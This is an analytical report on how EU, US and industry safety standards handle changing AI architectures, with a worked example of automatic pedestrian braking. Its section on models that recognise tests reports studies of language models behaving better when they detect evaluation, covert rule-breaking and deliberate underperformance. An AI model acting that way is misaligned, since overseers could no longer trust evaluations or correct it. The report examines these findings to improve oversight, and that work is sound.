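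The first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering how an organisation that provides AI systems defines, implements and maintains its quality management system. It applies to any industry. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. When it came out, other standards, such as those on risk management, datasets, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness, were still in preparation.

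This standard, like the management audits that the Netherlands proposed for carmakers, covers the company and not the detector it sells. Even the standard on accuracy is unlikely to specify how reliably a detector must recognize hands near blades, because it also has to serve medical scanners and recruitment software. It will more probably set out how a provider should choose a metric and justify a target. The legislature would then have delegated the decision to a committee, which would have passed it on to the provider, leaving an assessor with the same problem as under ISO/PAS 8800.

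Lawmakers cited the late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay in applying Article 15 until detailed standards are available is good evidence that broad wording can last but is not enough on its own. The article needed no revision for technical reasons between 2024 and 2026, even though the leading models changed enormously. But providers could not be expected to comply with it at a reasonable cost without the standards, which will need frequent revision.

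Some products will leave the high-risk category. The Omnibus narrows the term "safety component" to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that only trims a gas boiler's fuel use therefore serves efficiency, while one that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out serves safety. Because the provider decides the intended purpose, it could try to describe every function as efficiency. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The fuel-saving network would therefore qualify if a mistake could fill a kitchen with carbon monoxide, whatever the provider called it. This test depends on the consequences of failure, so it works for any technique.

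### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's braking system or an aircraft's runway detector. The Act leaves both industries under their own safety laws and requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes rules under those laws. Engineers who understand the consequences of failing to detect a runway can then choose the evidence. EASA's proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, follow from such a clause.

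The Omnibus inserts the same paragraph into seven articles of the aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a technical correction that does not change aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures.

This group now includes machinery. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can gain the presumption of conformity by following those written for the AI Act. Orrick reports that the Commission must also request standards that satisfy both the AI Act and the older product laws, so that a company can follow one set.

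Accuracy thresholds are better set in sectoral law, because only people in the sector know how much error the rest of the machine can tolerate. The weakness is that rule-makers for aircraft and cars need only take Article 15 "into account", so they could consider it carefully and still adopt rules that require little. The machinery clause is stricter and requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

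### Codes and frameworks for frontier models

Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard yet, but they can show compliance through a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity, as the Omnibus confirms. California relies on the developer's own published framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written such frameworks before any law required them.

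| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework | Each developer that signs | Each large frontier developer |
| Risks it must cover | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus any others the developer finds | Catastrophes that kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cost over $1 billion |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The developer, with reasons | The developer |
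| Who sees it | The Commission's AI Office | The public, apart from redactions |

The European code and California's law are both management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, and neither depends on transformers. The code requires more, because signatories have to justify their risk limits to an office that can question them and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. California's law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer with a vague framework has few specific obligations. But because the frameworks are published, outsiders can compare companies' commitments, which is harder under the European code.

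Under both, the important decisions depend on tests of the finished model. In a typical framework, the developer commits not to release a model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon unless it has stronger safeguards. This is close to an outcome requirement, and it should carry over across architectures as well as a speed limit does across types of car. However, it depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use.

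### Models that recognise a test

Joe Needham and colleagues tested that assumption in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random evaluation as more likely to be an evaluation than a random real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

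Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or sabotaging a task. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and experiments that varied this belief showed that the belief lowered the rate of covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel under Yoshua Bengio, reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

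Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a covert action. By the formula for test driving, its true rate of covert actions is below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 trials are informative, and they show only that the rate is below one in 100. If it recognises all of them, a safe model and an unsafe one pass equally often, and the ratio R falls to 1. Volkswagen deliberately made its cars run cleaner in tests, but a language model can behave better in tests without anyone having intended it.

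Signatories of the EU code commit to minimising the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing badly. Some of the available methods would work better than others on a new architecture. Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, as Schoen and colleagues did, but a future model might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. They can also look inside the network for a pattern of activity that accompanies recognition and suppress it. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more. The pattern is specific to one set of weights, so researchers have to find it again in every new model.

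Tests built from records of real use are harder for a model to recognise and require no knowledge of its internals. Monitoring a model after release has the same advantages. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will allow 72 hours, whatever kind of model caused it. These reports come from real use, so there is no test for the model to recognise, but they arrive only after the harm or near miss.

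## One braking function through three architectures

Incident reports arrive only after harm or a near miss, so approval still depends on clauses that somebody can check beforehand. The clauses described so far are hard to compare because each document has its own examples. They are easier to compare on a single function, such as automatic braking for pedestrians in a self-driving city car that travels at up to 50 km/h. The car needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed, assuming the braking force and delay in Regulation 157's cut-in formula.

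### The three designs

The convolutional design has one forward camera. A convolutional network draws a box around each pedestrian and gives the box a score, and ordinary code estimates the distance. A hand-written planner brakes if a pedestrian is in the car's path and less than 25 metres away.

The transformer design uses the same planner and has six cameras. A transformer combines the camera images and outputs each pedestrian's position, in metres, on an overhead map of the surroundings.

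In the end-to-end design, one network turns the camera images into the car's path for the next four seconds, without a planner. The path is eight points, one for each half second, and the car slows down when the points are closer together. The network learned by imitating recordings of human drivers, and the developer retrains it every month with new recordings.

The clauses below are invented, but each follows the pattern of a real document. EASA and the FAA regulate aviation, and the AI Act leaves cars to vehicle safety law, so the EASA, FAA and AI Act clauses only illustrate types of requirement and would not govern pedestrian braking in practice.

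| Clause | Convolutional detector and planner | Transformer and same planner | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method table (ISO 26262): tests shall cover every branch of the software | Works for the planner, vacuous for the detector | Works for the planner, vacuous for the transformer | Vacuous, because almost no branching code remains |
| Scenario target (SOTIF): no needless hard braking in 15,000 hours | Works | Works, after a new drive | Works, but each monthly version needs its own drive |
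| Dataset rule (ISO/PAS 8800): every pedestrian within 50 metres in the training images shall have a correct label | Works | Works, though the labels are now positions and not boxes | Stops applying, because the model learns from recorded driving without pedestrian labels |
| Safety-case claim (UL 4600): the perception system reports every pedestrian on the car's path before the distance falls to 25 metres | Works | Works, with new evidence | Stops applying, because nothing reports pedestrians |
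| Learning-process objective (EASA): the developer shall give an upper limit on the model's average error on new data | Works, if the error is the share of pedestrians missed | Works, with fresh images | Nearly vacuous, because the error is the distance from a human driver's path |
| Trained-model property (FAA): slightly darker images shall not change whether the car brakes | Works | Works | Works as a test, but nobody can yet prove it for a large model |
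| Legal trigger (AI Act): a change that the first assessment did not foresee, and that affects compliance, requires a new assessment | Works | Works, and the new architecture probably triggers it | Impossible to meet if every retraining counts, vacuous if the first assessment allowed any retraining |

Little changes between the convolutional and transformer designs because the planner still receives a list of pedestrians. The developer has to collect new evidence but can leave nearly every clause as it is. Keeping the planner still carries a risk. Suppose it waits for three reports in a row before braking, because the old detector sometimes reported pedestrians who weren't there. At ten reports a second, this delays braking by 0.3 seconds, or 4 metres at 50 km/h. If the transformer already combines half a second of video before reporting anybody, the total delay is 0.8 seconds, or 11 metres.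 Every branch of the planner still passes its tests, so only a test of the whole function would reveal the problem.

In the end-to-end design, the method table covers almost nothing. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI models, while ISO 26262 applies to the non-AI parts and to the complete function. When a network takes over planning, the decision to brake therefore falls under the more general objectives of ISO/PAS 8800 instead of ISO 26262's tables.

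The learning-process objective becomes nearly useless for telling safe models from unsafe ones, because averages hide rare failures. Suppose the model's path is on average 0.5 metres from the human driver's. If a new version ignores a pedestrian in one scene out of 1,000 and ends up 20 metres too far along the road, the average rises by only 0.02 metres. The objective would be useful again if it limited how often the car fails to stop in simulated encounters, provided the simulator is realistic.

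### What disappears with the pedestrian output

Engineers can require a detector to report 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres and test that overnight on stored images. The images remain valid because the detector's reports do not change the scene. A recorded drive is much less useful for testing an end-to-end model because, as with shadow flights, it shows only what followed from the human driver's decisions. The developer therefore needs a simulator or a test track.

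It is also harder to tell why the car slowed down. At a crossing, an end-to-end model might react to the pedestrian, to the stripes on the road or to the brake lights of the car ahead. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) finds that learned correlations that are not necessarily causal often affect the predictions of such models. To find out what the model reacted to, the developer has to rerun the scene without the pedestrian, and again with a pedestrian where there is no crossing.

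Engineers also lose some practical tools with an end-to-end network. They have no detector score threshold to lower so that the system misses fewer pedestrians in exchange for more false alarms, and no list of detections to compare with the radar's.

Requiring every car to have a pedestrian output would still be a mistake, because it could exclude safer cars. A detector has to classify the shape behind a parked van as a person or not, and if the score is just below the threshold, the planner receives nothing. An end-to-end model can slow down a little for something that is probably not a person but might be. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) adds that nobody can write rules for every unusual situation, because the number of them is effectively unlimited.

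The evidence on which kind of car is safer is weak. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public evidence for end-to-end systems consists of benchmark scores. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) argues more broadly that the best-performing end-to-end models are the least suited to the enumeration that ISO 26262, SOTIF, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 all assume. This is true of ISO 26262, which requires evidence for individual software components (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). But SOTIF's count of needless braking and UL 4600's claims about the whole vehicle don't need a list of components, so the argument goes too far for them.

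### Calculating what happens between tests

A test in thick fog does not show how a network behaves in thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues tried to cover everything in between by calculation. In a simulator, they took a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same position and defined a family of blends:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

An algorithm called CROWN then uses the network's weights to calculate a range that the steering cannot leave for any value of s. The researchers repeated this at points along the whole road, averaged the results, and compared them with the steady steering error that would push the car out of its lane.

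The experiment used four small steering networks, two for a highway and two for a city road. On each road, one network was trained only in clear weather and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. Testing each network in all four conditions gave 16 cases. The four clear-weather cases are uninformative because clear images are the baseline. In ten of the other 12, the calculation agreed with simulated drives. In the remaining two, it did not certify a network that stayed in its lane, but it never certified one that left its lane.

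On the city road, the clear-weather network left its lane in both fog and low sun. With each condition at full strength, the calculated steering error was 69% of the tolerance in fog and 37% in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both. The error exceeded the tolerance only at intermediate strengths, reaching 187% in low sun. The researchers attribute the lane departures to these intermediate strengths, but the drives used the full-strength conditions, so something else must have contributed. The researchers want to test the intermediate conditions by driving.

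For the braking function, a similar calculation could show how far any degree of darkness moves the planned path, which is a stronger form of the FAA's sensitivity measure. A separate test would have to show that the car brakes, because a network that ignored its camera would be perfectly insensitive to darkness. Network size is a harder limit, because the calculation requires more computation as the network grows. The largest network in the study had about 102,000 neurons and controlled only the steering, at 20 miles per hour. Current driving models can have ten billion parameters.

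### When the model explains itself

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both a path and text, such as "slow down for the pedestrian". The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts interpretability among the clear advantages of these models. The text could replace the missing pedestrian output only if it is accurate and the car acts on it.

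In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the text that four such models had written and let each model finish its path from the altered version. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, to allow for sensitivity to wording, and compared the remaining change in the path with the change from blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, changing the stated decision moved the path at most 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about five times the effect of changing its meaning.

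*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result. Instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate aggressively produced nearly identical paths in the same scene, as long as the model had either camera images or its recent motion as input. If a tester can replace "brake for the pedestrian" with "accelerate" and get almost the same path, the text is poor evidence of why the car brakes.

The text could still be useful if it usually matches the path, because a mismatch would then be a warning. Manalu and colleagues found that AutoVLA's path went to the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 cases, even though the path barely depended on the text's meaning. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 cases. The second figure may be too low, because the researchers judged the side by where the path ended, without reference to the lane. A car that nudges left on a road bending right can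 end up well to the right of where it was pointing.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided this problem by having people judge 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 from simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they described things the images did not support. Worryingly for the braking function, texts about yielding were reliable in only three of eight cases. For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the path did not match the text. Of those 26 paths, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the paths that matched their texts.

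The researchers then built a monitor in which a language model compares the text with the path, including the path's position in its lane. The best version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. It was less precise at detecting danger, flagging seven of nine unsafe paths but also 18 of 91 safe ones. Safe paths therefore avoided an alarm 80% of the time and unsafe ones 22% of the time, so the ratio R is 3.6. This is useful evidence, but it includes only nine unsafe paths, and people had already removed the unreliable texts, which isn't possible in a moving car.

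Language also creates a new hazard if passengers can instruct the car. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents argument templates for two claims, that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, and applies them to a driving model in a simulator. Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous when somebody is behind the car. None of the seven braking clauses in the table would require a developer to test how the car handles instructions, because they all assume that it responds only to the road.

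### Adding parts that engineers can check

One remedy is to add an auxiliary output, an extra branch of the end-to-end network trained to report pedestrians. The dataset rule and the safety-case claim would then apply again, but meeting them might prove little, because the network could report a pedestrian correctly and still drive on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) says that such outputs give clues to a model's understanding of the scene but little insight into its inner workings. It proposes extracting interpretable features from the network's internal activity instead, though the developer would probably have to repeat this after every monthly retraining.

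In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) kept an end-to-end planner unchanged and had a separate vision-language model write down facts about the scene, such as the positions of road users and the distance to the first required stop. A program then used explicit rules to remove any proposed path that contradicted those facts. On a difficult benchmark, the driving score rose from 41.2 to 43.6.

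The gain may not come from the facts. Jain and colleagues also switched to the planner's next-best path at the same moments without consulting any facts, and the fact check beat this baseline by only 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.2. With exact facts from maps and annotations, its lead was 3.6 points, clearly above zero. In the simulator, the stated fact was correct in only 40% of interventions. In a separate check on real images, the vision-language model found 87% of road users within 20 metres, which is far too few for a last safeguard. The method does give an assessor a stated reason for every intervention. Jain and colleagues say this supports a safety case but does not replace evidence that the facts are right.

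A separate safety channel, similar to Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope, goes further. For instance, a radar and a short conventional program could brake for any obstacle directly ahead, whatever the end-to-end model plans. Suppose the model fails to brake for one pedestrian in 1,000 and the channel misses one in 100. If the failures were independent, the car would fail for one in 100,000. But both have trouble detecting somebody who steps out from behind a van. If the channel misses a fifth of the pedestrians that the model misses, the car fails for one in 5,000.

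The channel must also be able to override the model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an encounter with animals crossing the road in which a rule-based monitor requested braking, but the system kept the original plan because it had a higher score, and the car hit the animals. A clause that prohibits the driving model from cancelling the channel's braking would fit any architecture. But the channel's false alarms would then stop the car too, so the developer would have to repeat the 15,000-hour test with the model and channel running together. An emergency channel also wouldn't keep the model from driving too fast past a school.

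### Deciding what an update affects

Change impact analysis means working out which parts of a system a change could affect, so that engineers repeat only the tests for those parts. After each retraining of the end-to-end model, the developer must retest every safety-case claim about stopping for pedestrians, but claims about the brakes or the radar program remain valid.

Changing one part of a system can also affect parts that nobody changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulatory think tank CERRE, gives the example of a hospital system that estimates the risk of surgery. An update makes its scores more accurate, but a separate alarm system on the ward sets its thresholds from those scores and may now perform worse. Similarly, the planner that waits for three reports may perform worse when the perception model changes.

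Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and must be reassessed, although EU product guidance allows the provider to reuse tests for unaffected aspects. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial. A model that the developer retrains and freezes each month does not learn in use, but documented, planned retraining should still be exempt because the general definition excludes planned changes.

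CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider who writes "we will retrain the model as necessary" has a plan that allows any retraining. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the subject, which were still in preparation in June 2026. CERRE suggests supporting the guidelines with performance thresholds, as long as these do not interfere with technological neutrality.

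The US Food and Drug Administration has a more developed scheme for medical devices. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of the changes' impact. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the agency has also drafted guidance applying such plans to devices without AI, so the idea is not specific to learned models.

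### One update under these rules

Suppose fleet data show that version 12 of the end-to-end model often brakes late for people on electric scooters at dusk. The developer has an American-style plan that allows new weights and new recordings from the same cameras, but no change to the architecture, the speed limit or the operational design domain. It also sets limits for two groups of simulated scenes. The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that scooters at dusk make up 1% of encounters and that the rest resemble daytime encounters with pedestrians.

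| Late stops | Limit | Version 12 | Version 13 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooters at dusk, in 1,000 scenes | 10 | 40 | 5 | 6 |
| Pedestrians by day, in 10,000 scenes | 5 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Expected in 100,000 real encounters | none | 70 | 154 | 46 |

Version 13 fixes the scooter problem but more than doubles the total number of late stops. Under the plan, the developer cannot release it. If the AI Act applied and the first assessment had included the same limits, releasing version 13 would be a substantial modification because the model would no longer comply with those limits.

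Version 14 meets both limits. The developer repeats the 15,000-hour test for needless braking and releases the model without a new application. The evidence for the brakes and the radar program remains valid, but the developer has to test the combination again. Under the AI Act's definition, no new assessment is necessary because the change was planned and the system still complies. Without a plan, the developer would have to argue about whether an improvement "affects" compliance.

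For version 15, the developer wants to replace the network with a different architecture. The plan excludes this change, and both the American scheme and the European definition would probably require a fresh review. A plan that allowed any architecture that passes the same tests would be more neutral, but the test scenes come from the weaknesses of earlier versions and may miss those of a different architecture. The fresh review should therefore focus on finding new hazards, and the existing limits can stay.

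Repeated attempts weaken any plan, as they weaken a test-set bound. If each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing by luck and the developer tries five in a month, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new scenes for each. Guidance in other fields is often less specific. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for aircraft systems already in operation remains vague or depends on processes that developers and operators run themselves.

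### How quickly the documents change

Convolutional networks became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012. NVIDIA published an end-to-end steering network in 2016, and the transformer appeared in 2017. Transformers that combine images from several cameras spread through driving research around 2022. UniAD, which trains perception and planning together, appeared in 2023, and driving models that generate text explanations of their decisions were widespread by 2025.

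Slow publication only partly explains why standards lag behind. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 came out two years after NVIDIA's steering network and was still designed for handwritten code. Delay does the most harm to method tables, dataset rules and lists of hazards, whereas a limit on needless braking written in 2011 would still work today. The FDA's scheme, included in the table for comparison, began with a 2019 discussion paper, which Innolitics mentions in its copy of the guidance. The Federal Register (2024) announced the final version, and the law firm Knobbe Martens dates the current text to August 2025.

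| Document | Main dates | Longest wait | Driving models that appeared during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Editions in 2011 and 2018, third expected in 2028 | About 10 years | Multi-camera transformers, UniAD, vision-language-action models |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Published 2022, revision at working-draft stage in July 2026 | Over 4 years so far | UniAD, vision-language-action models |
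| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024, replacement projects registered October 2026 | 2 years so far | More vision-language-action models |
| UL 4600 | Proposed April 2018, editions in April 2020, March 2022 and March 2023 | Over 3 years since the current edition | Vision-language-action models |
| UN driving rules | Regulation 157 adopted June 2020, Regulation 185 adopted June 2026 | 6 years | Multi-camera transformers, UniAD, vision-language-action models |
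| EASA concept paper | First draft 2021, Issue 02 in March 2024, Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 | About 3 years | Multi-camera transformers, UniAD |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Committee formed 2019, publication planned for December 2026 | 7 years | Multi-camera transformers, UniAD, vision-language-action models |
| FAA policy on machine learning | Roadmap August 2024, no general policy by early December 2026 | Over 2 years so far | More vision-language-action models |
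| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021, in force August 2024, main high-risk rules apply from December 2027 | Over 6 years from proposal to application | Multi-camera transformers, UniAD, vision-language-action models |
| FDA change control plans | Discussion paper 2019, draft April 2023, final December 2024, reissued August 2025 | About 4 years | Multi-camera transformers |
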